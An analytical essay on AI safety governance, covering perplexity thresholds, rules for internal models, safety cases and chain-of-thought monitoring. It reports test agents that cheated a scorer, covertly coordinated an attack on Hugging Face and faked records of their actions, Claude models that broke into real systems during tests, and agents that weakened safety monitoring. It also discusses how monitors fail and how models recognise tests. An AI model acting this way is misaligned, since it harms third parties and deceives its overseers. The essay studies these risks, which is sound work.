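Deciding when the rule applies would take less judgement if every developer could measure the same number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a number on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from a single simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. In his view, other techniques mostly make use of the result. He therefore recommends that developers measure how well their models predict, and use the figure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI hopes that developers will set common limits based on this figure.

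The measure is perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average them. The average is the log-perplexity, also known as the loss, and perplexity is its exponential. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

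log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive tokens. The negative logarithms are about 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which average 1.386, and e^1.386 is 4. A score of 4 means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

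OpenAI published its log-perplexity scores going back several years. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and about 0.91 for GPT-4 (about 2.5), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 (about 2.1) started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68 (about 2). Raschka describes the test material as computer code that the developers held back from training.

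These differences look small beside the differences in what the models can do, which makes it hard to say where on the scale superintelligence would begin. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but Constantin reports that it hasn't said where the first limit should be. Developers would therefore be working out which scores are dangerous as they reached them.

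Comparing companies is also difficult, partly because they cut text into tokens differently. In the worked case, the passage had three tokens and a probability of 1/64. If another company's model gave the passage the same probability but divided it into two tokens, its perplexity would be the square root of 64, or 8, instead of 4. It would look twice as uncertain despite predicting the passage equally well. Developers could avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI's own curve is also open to some doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

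### Kaplan's figures and objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, in part because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Most recent models then go through reinforcement learning, where developers reward them for solving problems, writing code or behaving as intended. Loss does not measure what a model gains in this second stage.

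Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models shows how much this can matter. The loss figures below come from 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the post. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, where higher is better, and also appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
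| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. Similarly, loss hardly changed between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the capability score rose from 130 to 140.

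Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily get around a limit by changing how it trains a model so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Keeping test questions secret, the usual protection against cheating, would not prevent this, because it only stops people from scoring too well, and here the developer would want to score badly. Inspectors would need to look at how the developer trained the model as well as at its measured loss.

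He also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act in ways people don't intend. A model that learns to earn rewards may learn to exploit mistakes in how developers assign them. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic says it has thousands of environments for this kind of training and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly designed limit could make models less safe while slowing their progress.

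In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tries to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index rose about 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the figure carried over to the leading companies, capping perplexity would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would carry over, and companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

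Loss can still be a useful measure. Kaplan's objections count most against using it alone, and Pachocki proposed limits that combine it with other measurements. Loss may also work better than computing power, the other obvious measure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each. Better data and methods make this possible, and loss reflects those improvements while a count of operations doesn't.

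Anthropic's published chart also includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, which outsiders could not easily have learned about otherwise. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anyone who judged the company's capabilities by its released models would therefore have underestimated them.

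Kaplan also suggests tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer than perplexity to what makes a system dangerous, but Anthropic has struggled to define the research speed-up in its own threshold. Perplexity seems most useful as an early warning. If it fell sharply, a developer could be required to carry out the slower assessments before continuing, without anyone having to claim that a particular score amounts to superintelligence.

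### Whether superintelligence is a useful trigger

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to setting such a threshold at all. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that intelligence is not a single scale on which machines will overtake people, and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People have always used tools to increase their power, they argue, and will use AI the same way. A model gains power mainly when people connect it to other systems and rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades in most of the economy, because organisations change slowly and safety-critical industries are especially cautious. On this view, a rule that applies only to superintelligence is based on the wrong property, and regulators should care more about whether a system controls a power station than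 about its score on a general test.

Access does matter, and some thresholds already reflect this. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have moderate abilities to pursue goals and deceive. OpenAI's April 2026 definition of superintelligence partly addresses the point about tools, since it compares AI with people who have AI to help them.

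Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard in AI research. A hospital might need years to approve a new system, but an AI company can use its latest model on its own code the same day. If that work produces a better model, the cycle can continue while other organizations are still deciding whether to buy the first one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research has bottlenecks too, and Anthropic accepts that doubling the inputs to research need not double progress. But Anthropic's November determination is evidence that progress may speed up anyway, although it rests on a forecast by a company judging its own work.

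The objection is therefore stronger against using superintelligence as the only trigger than against using capability thresholds. The rule may need to apply sooner to a moderately capable system that helps train its successor and has access to the company's security controls than to a far more capable one that only answers mathematics questions on an isolated computer.

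## Whether the rule covers building and internal use as well as release

A promise that covers only release leaves a company free to train, test and use a dangerous model before releasing it. OpenAI's Astra is a recent example. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the higher of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released the model four weeks later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. A rule about release would not have limited what OpenAI did with Astra in its own data centres during those four weeks.

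### From training to release

During reinforcement learning, a model often takes actions as well as writing text, such as running code, installing software or searching the web, usually inside a sandbox. Developers also test the model, often without the safeguards that users would encounter, to find out the most it can do. If they use it internally, it works on the company's own code and experiments. Release, if it happens, comes last. These stages overlap, since developers test models during training and staff may start using a model before the tests are complete.

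The companies' commitments take effect at different points along the way:

| Stage | What the developer does with the model | Commitments that can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Builds it and has it practise tasks | The Seoul pledge, which covers development; Microsoft's promise to stop developing a system that could run away from people; OpenAI's rule for Critical models |
| Testing | Measures its abilities, often with safeguards off | The same as in training |
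| Internal use | Gives it work on code and research | The same as in training; Anthropic's duty to report on some internal models; OpenAI's norm of November 2025, if "deploy" includes internal use |
| Release | Gives outsiders access | All of the above; OpenAI's rule for High models; Microsoft's promise to contain and align a superintelligent system first |

OpenAI's rules start earlier for more dangerous models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a version in which a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. This order is sensible, but OpenAI can apply the stricter rule only once it knows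 a model's level, and it learned Astra's level by testing a model that already existed.

The principle is also difficult to apply to every stage because developers have to run a model before they can find out whether it is aligned. Similarly, a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus has to handle it to learn what it does, and relies on airlocks and filters until it knows more. Developers likewise have to rely on control at first, when they understand the model least, and can demand good evidence of alignment only later.

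### Why internal models need limits

An internal model often has access that no customer would get. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for sabotage, which Anthropic expects to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. If such a system had an unwanted goal and helped to select training data and analyse test results, it could pass the goal on to its successor and make the successor's safety results look reassuring. The company might then release the successor believing it was safe.

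Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research on a large scale, every developer be able to argue that even malicious employees with the fullest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. It thinks this will probably require rules that staff can't get around, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation unilaterally.

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could use its best models to automate its research without outsiders noticing, which could lead to a loss of control or give that company enormous power. Both dangers arise before release, and delaying release might make the second one worse.

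### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve secret data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done.

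*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of its machines.

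The agents were trying to cheat on their tests. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use did not allow the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents soon found another way to get the secret data, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they feared, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

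Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, although the fakes the investigators found were small trials. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were trying to fool the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, but agents that can falsify records to fool a scorer could also mislead the staff who read those records.

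About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule covering only release would not have applied to it. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training runs since May. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the end of that month, but OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July were not aware of its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

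The investigators acknowledge that OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, and that they could not run the main research model. They depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they aren't confident that they would have noticed any deception in its analysis. Hugging Face discovered the attack independently, so the attack itself is not in doubt. The account of the agents' motives is less certain, and the investigators did not study how those motives arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

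OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. The damage in July was small, but the incident shows that a model can harm another company while its developer is still testing it.

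### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

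The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of its records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real. In the fourth case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

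In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, after further analysis, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed them to carry on. Its staff re-ran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, each Claude model had worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

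Anthropic was assessing its own models, but some of its findings are unfavorable to the company. It admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about a simulation misled them too. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

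OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have detected the July attack as unsafe, and Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The version of a model that customers use can therefore be safer than the version in the laboratory, which a rule that begins at release does not cover.

Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards. With the filters on, they would learn how well the filters worked but not what the model could do if someone got around them. It therefore makes more sense to strengthen the isolation around tests than to stop testing. Proper isolation from the internet would probably have been enough in Anthropic's four cases, but in OpenAI's case the agents broke through the isolation.

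### How policies treat internal models

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered misalignment during internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that month, welcomed this but objected that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked. It concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

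The events of July exposed a narrower gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

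OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. That is a considerable expense for work that brings in no customers, which suggests the company takes the risk seriously. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also states that the danger of a model taking harmful actions on its own applies to internal development as well as release. OpenAI plans to extend its framework across training and deployment.

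Anthropic deals with internal models mainly by reporting on them. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the scope Anthropic set in February 2026 covers every released model and any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the released ones. These internal models include, at a minimum, those that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

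The July 2026 version keeps that minimum but otherwise changes the test. Anthropic must now cover an internal model if its risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report. When Anthropic decides that an internal model's risks in these areas go well beyond everything it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

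There are good reasons for this narrower scope. An unreleased model can't help a member of the public make a biological weapon, and a new report on every experimental model would mostly repeat the previous one. But because models are compared with earlier reports, several models, each slightly riskier than the last, might not trigger an extra report between the regular ones. The scope also depends on which models Anthropic counts as "internally deployed", and it may not count a model that it only tests. The internal research model that broke into outside accounts was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, so a report on Mythos 5 might have removed any duty to cover the research model separately.

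The 30 days also start when Anthropic makes its decision, by which time it can already be using the model. A later Risk Report must discuss whether such decisions still look reasonable. This reporting helps outsiders, who would otherwise learn little about unreleased models, judge internal use, but only after it has begun. The embedded evaluators Amodei has promised could learn of problems sooner, because their job includes assessing how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.

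### Release gradually, withhold or refuse to build

Even people who agree that superintelligence could be catastrophic disagree about which stage should have the strictest rule. OpenAI has long argued for releasing models gradually. In 2023, it wrote that people should learn from less powerful versions to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". Its staff can't foresee everything that millions of users will do with a model, and governments can't write sensible rules for a model they have never seen. OpenAI also said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If so, a company that stopped improving its models might learn less about how to make them safe.

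MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, whose author does not speak for the whole institute, objects that a company can't learn this way once a mistake could kill everyone. The essay argues that scientists aren't obliged to run an experiment just because they are uncertain how it will end, and it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to build superintelligence. It also criticises OpenAI's hope that advanced AI will help solve alignment, because nobody knows whether a system able to do this would already be dangerous.

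The July incident raises another problem for gradual release. OpenAI can learn from its customers about the models they use, but the model behind most of the attack had no customers. While the most advanced models stay inside the company, gradual release provides experience only with weaker ones. That experience may still carry over to the stronger ones, but the company needs other safeguards in the meantime.

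Safe Superintelligence originally planned to release nothing before its safe superintelligence was ready. The company argued that this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. A developer with no product can spend another year on a safety problem without missing a launch date or losing customers. It would also avoid showing rivals what was possible and so drawing them into a race.

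Sutskever has since become less sure that the company should go straight to superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in the plan but gave two reasons it might change. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and it would be valuable for people to see powerful AI at work in the world. He thought people find such AI hard to imagine until they see it. He said that even if the company did go straight to superintelligence, it would release the system gradually.

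Sutskever changed his mind for good reasons, and he is now closer to OpenAI's position. His original plan would have protected the public from an unsafe product, but it allowed the company to build and run the system first, so all the early danger would have been in the laboratory, where outsiders can see least. Withholding a system makes people safer only if the company can also contain it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets the limit at development, before internal use or release. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Virgin founder Richard Branson. None of the chief executives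 of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had signed it when it came out.

The best argument for the statement is that a superintelligent model can't escape if it hasn't been built. If such a model could get out of a sandbox during its first week of training, rules about testing, internal use and release would all come too late. The statement also calls for consensus, so a company could not approve its own work. It calls for public support because people who never chose to take the risk would share it.

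A ban on building superintelligence is harder to apply than a ban on releasing it. Developers can test a finished model before release, but to obey a ban on building, they would have to predict which training run would produce superintelligence and stop well before it. Nobody knows how large that safety margin should be. A scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely might also never form, in which case the ban would be permanent and people would lose whatever benefits a safe superintelligence could have brought. Supporters could accept this, since a permanent ban would be right if nobody ever learned how to build one safely.

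Critics might add that scientists can't reach a consensus about systems they aren't allowed to build. Amodei's September essay partly answers this, although he opposes halting development. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers could make much progress without building anything stronger. They would still have to decide how far their findings apply to superintelligence.

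## What would show that a system is aligned and controlled

Under OpenAI's principle, a developer may deploy a superintelligent system once people can robustly align and control it, but OpenAI didn't specify what evidence would show this. Test results alone can't show it, because no developer can test every situation that a widely used system will meet. Engineers who design nuclear plants and railway signals have a similar problem, and many of them deal with it by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) urges AI developers to build up safety cases for increasingly capable systems.

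### The parts of a safety case

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" once their AI systems have enough ability and access to do serious sabotage. The argument should show that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Suppose a company wants to make this argument about a model that writes most of its code.

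The company starts with a claim, which must be specific enough to check, such as "This model, working on our code with these permissions, will not secretly change how we train its successor." That claim specifies a system, a use and a harm, while "The model is safe" is too vague. If the company later gives the model access to its security controls, the company needs to make a new case because the permissions have changed.

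The company then needs evidence for the claim, and Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds. They can restrict what the model can reach, review its code and monitor its work. They can test whether it can do irreversible damage, which generally means damage that nobody notices. They can also look for signs that it tends to deceive or manipulate people. Anthropic thinks the case can be fairly simple at first and rely mostly on what the model can't do. A model that makes clumsy mistakes whenever it tries to hide a change in the code isn't much of a threat, whatever its goals. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and it wouldn't work for a superintelligent system, which would by definition be better than the reviewers at nearly everything.

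Each piece of evidence depends on assumptions, such as that the model did its best on a test of ability, or that monitoring covers every way it could do harm. The company should write these assumptions down so that critics can challenge them. It should also ask whether its safeguards could fail for the same reason. If code review and monitoring each miss 1% of harmful changes, only 1 change in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are independent, but 1 in 100 does when they miss the same changes. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, for example, the model's own mistake would also have misled its monitors.

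Finally, the company has to state what doubt remains and why it is acceptable. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for sabotage but won't guarantee it, because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic also recommends a much higher standard for systems that can automate AI research. By then, AI may be doing much of the work behind the risk assessments, and people would have to consider whether the AI had tampered with the evidence.

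Anthropic doesn't quantify "strong argument", and it admits that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment is. It therefore thinks that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. It hasn't promised to meet the standard regardless of what its rivals do, but it does promise to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports.

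Arguing that a risk is acceptable is harder than describing it. Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed its threshold for automated research. In it, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 came close to such a case. When METR, an outside group, reviewed part of the August 2026 Risk Report, it accepted the conclusion but rejected a step in the argument.

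### What a clean test record can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, and even perfect results prove less than one might expect. Suppose a system gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If it fails at a rate p, its chance of getting through n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

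After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, so the system could still fail up to about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials can't establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the kind of failure. A company could tolerate a thousand rude answers in a million, but not a thousand attempts to take over its servers. The chance of failure also rises with the length of the task. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a task of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

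OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work for long periods. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. During limited internal use in 2026, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then wrote new tests based on those failures and started monitoring the whole course of a task. Tests can miss failures like these even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI often bases its tests on a particular threat, so a danger that nobody has thought of may not have a test.

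The 3,000 trials may also not be independent, because developers can produce thousands of trials by varying a much smaller number of scenarios. If the 3,000 consist of 100 scenarios with 30 variations each, and the system's behaviour depends only on the scenario, the developer has effectively run 100 trials, and the bound rises to about 1 in 34.

All these figures assume that the system behaves in tests as it would in use, which may be false if it can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 99% of the 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 trials show how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real, and 30 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1 in 10 on its failure rate. If it also recognises real use, that bound allows about 95,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every test, the trials put no limit on how often it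 fails in use.

A model might behave carefully in situations that look like tests because its training rewarded that behaviour, even if it has no secret plan. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test, as Anthropic learned when its models broke into real systems that they had taken for simulated ones.

Tests also differ from real use in what a system could get away with. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI that turned against people could succeed. Developers can safely test an AI only in situations where it couldn't succeed, but they need to know what it would do in situations where it could. An AI that behaves well in tests may be safe, or it may have noticed that it couldn't get away with misbehaving.

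Developers can narrow both gaps. They can build tests from records of real work, or train a model to have a known flaw and see whether auditors find it. They can also use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Anthropic plans to use interpretability in its alignment assessments and to test its own auditing methods by attacking them. These methods would make a clean record more informative, but the developer would still need a reason to expect good behaviour in situations it hadn't tested.

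### How well developers can align systems now

Pachocki considers generalisation, the carrying over of behaviour to new situations, the fundamental challenge of alignment. He distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A system has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the goal that people set for it. It has value alignment if it holds to broad principles and acts reasonably even when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. If a hospital asked a system with only goal alignment to cut costs, the system might cancel expensive treatments that patients needed. Pachocki accepts that the boundary is blurry, since understanding a goal often means working out the intentions behind it. But when he writes about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment.

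Developers mainly use two methods to align a model. They can reward it for good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI judging its actions against written principles. Pachocki says this can be very effective on average but depends on training that covers the right situations. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not try to manipulate people, but they took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other situations. Developers can also draw on what a model has already learned about good behaviour from text, for instance by training it on carefully chosen examples. Later training on very hard objectives can undo this. The model may still produce reasoning that sounds well-meaning, but distort it to justify whatever achieves the objective.

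Pachocki wrote in a September 2026 essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This judgement deserves weight because it comes from the chief scientist of a company that profits from fast progress. It concerns the pace of development, though, and doesn't imply that current models are too dangerous to use. In the same essay, Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

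Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had taken a similar view in November 2025. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Holding both views is reasonable, because people can still check much of what current models do, and checking will get harder as models become more capable than people.

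Anthropic's August Risk Report and its November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 are also more reassuring about the present than about the future. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach the point where AI systems improve themselves with little human help.

### Relying on AI to solve alignment

Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI therefore wants to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. He also argues that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The plan could still work if each system helped people understand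 a slightly stronger one. But if people wrongly trusted one system, its mistakes could affect their judgement of every later system.

The essay MIRI published on OpenAI's approach argues that nobody knows how to make a system that reliably tries to solve alignment, because doing so would already require a solution to alignment. OpenAI's plan fails if systems can cause a global catastrophe before they can solve alignment.

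The essay also criticises OpenAI for leaving out its own earlier warnings. As an example of a safety method that scales, OpenAI cites its June 2022 finding that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in AI-written summaries. A year later, the company wrote that humans would be unable to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and that its alignment techniques would therefore not scale to superintelligence. The essay compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement about global warming. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since OpenAI acknowledged that its plan was "not yet proven" and has since published Pachocki's warnings. But the essay is right to put the burden of proof on the developer, as OpenAI's own principle does.

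OpenAI's plan seems most promising for problems people can measure. For example, a company could count how often a model deceives users and have AI agents try remedies until the number fell. A reliable score would be much harder to find for a system more capable than the people assessing it.

Without such a score, somebody has to judge which research to believe. Suppose a company tests whether a model can do this, using 100 pairs of safety proposals for which experts have picked the better one. A model that guessed would usually agree with the experts on 40 to 60 pairs, so a score of 60 would be weak evidence of good judgement. Even a much higher score would only show that the model judges roughly as the experts do, and they may be wrong about how to align a superintelligence.

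### Monitoring first or containment first

Since developers can't yet prove that a system is aligned, they need a way to notice when it isn't. According to Constantin, OpenAI's November 2026 proposal would make the first capability threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This follows from Pachocki's view that, without a theory of generalisation, being able to check alignment techniques is arguably more important than the techniques themselves. A developer that can't tell what a system is doing, or why, has little reason to trust other evidence that the system is aligned. Monitorability is also fairly easy to measure, for example by getting a model to misbehave in a known way and counting how often a monitor detects it.

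OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. The company tries to reward only the results of this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. For the same reason, OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it launched o1-preview, an early reasoning model. If users had been able to read it, OpenAI might have come under pressure to train the model to make its reasoning look better.

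Pachocki writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this method. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was unintentional. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment* (Park, 2026) calls the results in Astra's system card a "monitorability collapse". In October 2026, ABC News reported that, according to OpenAI, some of the company's agents had weakened its own safety monitoring.

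This decline may be difficult to avoid. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on better text predictors can do more without written reasoning. If so, the two measures OpenAI proposes are connected. People would learn less from reading the chain of thought as perplexity falls, so a limit based on monitorability could take effect without anyone deciding which perplexity score is dangerous. But the correlation might not last, and developers might find better ways to monitor models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving its new reasoning to the monitor improved monitoring. Pachocki also hopes to train monitors that can read a model's internal activity directly.

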